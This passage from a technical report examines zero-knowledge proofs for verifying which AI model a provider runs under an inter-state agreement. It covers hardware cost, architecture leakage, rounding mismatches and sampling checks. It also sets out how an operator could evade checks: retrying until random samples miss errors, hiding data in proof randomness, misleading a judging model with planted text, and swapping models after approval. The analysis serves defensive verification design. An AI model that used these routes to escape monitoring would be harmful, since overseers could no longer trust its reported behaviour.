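Developers keep the sizes of the leading models secret, and none of these results covers one of those models. We can roughly estimate the hardware needed from Cankaya's sample of 3,200 requests, each with 6,000 tokens, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. If the computation FlashProve needs rose in proportion to the weights used and the number of tokens, about 13 H100s could prove the sample in a day. Cankaya estimated that three server CPUs could replay it, or at least 30 if they had to imitate a GPU's rounding. Either amount of hardware is negligible in a data centre with 200,000 GPUs.

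The proportional rule is an assumption, and FlashProve cannot yet handle requests of 6,000 tokens because its limit is 1,024. Longer texts also require more work per token because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. In Sable, these comparisons make up about half the work at 16,384 tokens.

The largest models may not fit current provers either. FlashProve already needs about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory in addition to the GPU. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding processor threads does little to speed up existing provers. The limited speedup matters less for the two states than for a customer waiting for an answer, because the operator can prove separate requests on separate machines.

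Some claims about larger models rest on designs or very few tests. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework meant to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, by proving small pieces and merging the proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that proves a sample of a model's layers, and reports a single test run on a model with 70 billion weights.

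Independent measurements are also scarce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) did repeat a published test, on a model with 270 million weights, and reached 89 per cent of the reported speed. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that real-time proofs for leading models look increasingly plausible in the coming years, and that some groups want to prove how much computation a training run used.

### What a proof can still reveal

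FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, because the equations depend on the number and size of the layers. Many companies treat these details as trade secrets, and Anthropic withholds them even from METR.

The operator could hide the architecture by padding every model to a common maximum size, but this would make proofs take more computation. If a model uses 30 billion weights per token and the maximum is 100 billion, each proof would take about three times as much. Song's system is designed to hide the depth, the width and the use of experts behind public size limits, but this feature is unfinished, and the current version still fixes the rough shape of some models.

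The time the operator takes to make a proof could also reveal something about the weights, and Anthropic's prototype does not address this. Sending proofs on a fixed schedule would help. Missing proofs are a harder problem because whether the prover succeeds can depend on hidden values inside the model. Song shows that even rare failures of this kind would reveal information after enough requests.

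Proofs are also much larger than a pass-or-fail answer. At 18.8 megabytes each, 3,000 proofs a day come to about 56 gigabytes. The operator's software chooses many random-looking numbers in each proof. The operator could use some of them to smuggle out the results of hidden work, and a spy who had altered the software could use them to steal weights. It would therefore be safer to check the proofs on a small computer inside the data centre and release only the verdict. The check doesn't require the weights, and the operator can repeat it to confirm the verdict.

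### Proving ordinary floating-point answers

FlashProve and Sable prove a whole-number version of the model, which often chooses different words from the floating-point version that companies normally run. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version disagreed with the 16-bit model's first choice at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. If the mismatches were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 answers of 100 tokens would match throughout at the lower rate. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers scored 192 stored floating-point answers and none matched completely.

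The operator could give its customers the whole-number version instead. Solberg found that this lowered two Qwen3 models' scores by at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions' first choices matched at only 86.3 per cent of positions. A company might accept these losses under a treaty, but it would have to convert and retest every model.

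The alternative is to tolerate some differences. FlashProve has an optional looser check, but Ticong notes that passing it does not show how the text was generated. An operator might be able to present a similar model's answer as an approved model's.

Song's system keeps the floating-point model and checks random pieces of the computation, allowing for rounding in each piece. By default, it is designed to catch an operator only if at least half the computation or half the tokens are wrong. If half the pieces are wrong, k random samples all miss them with probability (1/2)^k, so 20 samples should be enough if the operator has only one try. But the software derives its random choices from the operator's own commitments, so a cheating operator can make a trivial change and try again until the samples miss the errors.

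Song allows for 2^64 attempts and wants the total risk to be at most 2^−40. This requires

2^64 × (1/2)^k ≤ 2^−40,

so k must be at least 104. The system takes 105 samples from each of three groups, 315 in all. To catch errors that affect a tenth of the computation, it would need 2,073 samples, and each proof would cost about 6.6 times as much. The two states could manage with fewer, because the rival can supply the random numbers after the operator has committed.

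### Judging what a request was for

Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. Proving that the approved model ran does not help, because the proof would be valid even if the model had helped with a weapon. The operator could also run an agreed judging model on the same conversation and prove that run. The rival would then know that the verdict came from the agreed judge, but the judge could still be wrong, or the operator could have planted text that misled it.

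Proofs also rule out secret filters as a defence against planted text. To prove that a filter had run, the operator would have to know exactly what it did, and could then practise getting text past it.

A forbidden project may also consist of many requests that look harmless on their own. Judging 100 requests of 2,000 tokens together would require a proof covering 200,000 tokens, about 12 times the length of the longest text Solberg tested.

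### The trust that remains

For the check of approved models, the rival no longer has to trust any machine that reads the secrets, because even a sabotaged GPU cannot make a false statement pass a sound check. The operator never has to load its weights onto foreign hardware. Each side relies mainly on software it can write itself. The rival needs a correct proof-checking program, and the operator needs a proving program that leaks nothing.

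Mistakes in that software are a danger. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol secure. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But according to Help Net Security, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The fast programs have been tested but not formally proven correct.

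The states still need honest network taps. A proof assumes the committed question and answer are genuine, so it cannot reveal that somebody replaced them before the tap hashed them. The proof must also show that the tokens the model read are the data the tap hashed. Proving the hashing need not take long. In Solberg's system, proving one step of a common hash function takes 2.8 millionths of a second, and 200 kilobytes of traffic would need about 3,000 steps, or less than a hundredth of a second. The operator would also have to prove that it reassembled the packets correctly and, if the tap recorded encrypted traffic, that it decrypted them correctly.

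The records must also be complete, and proofs do not reveal work that never left the cluster. Song points out that a proof shows the provider has a valid record of the computation but not which GPU ran it, so the rival still needs a separate account of what the other GPUs were doing.

Finally, the two states must agree on which model each commitment on the approved list stands for. Ticong warns that customers should get a model's commitment from a trusted party, not only from the service they are checking. If the weights are secret, the operator could submit a harmless model for approval and put the commitment to a different one on the list. Every later proof about the second model would be valid. To prevent this, the operator should commit to the model before the approval tests begin, then prove that the committed model gave the answers that led to its approval.
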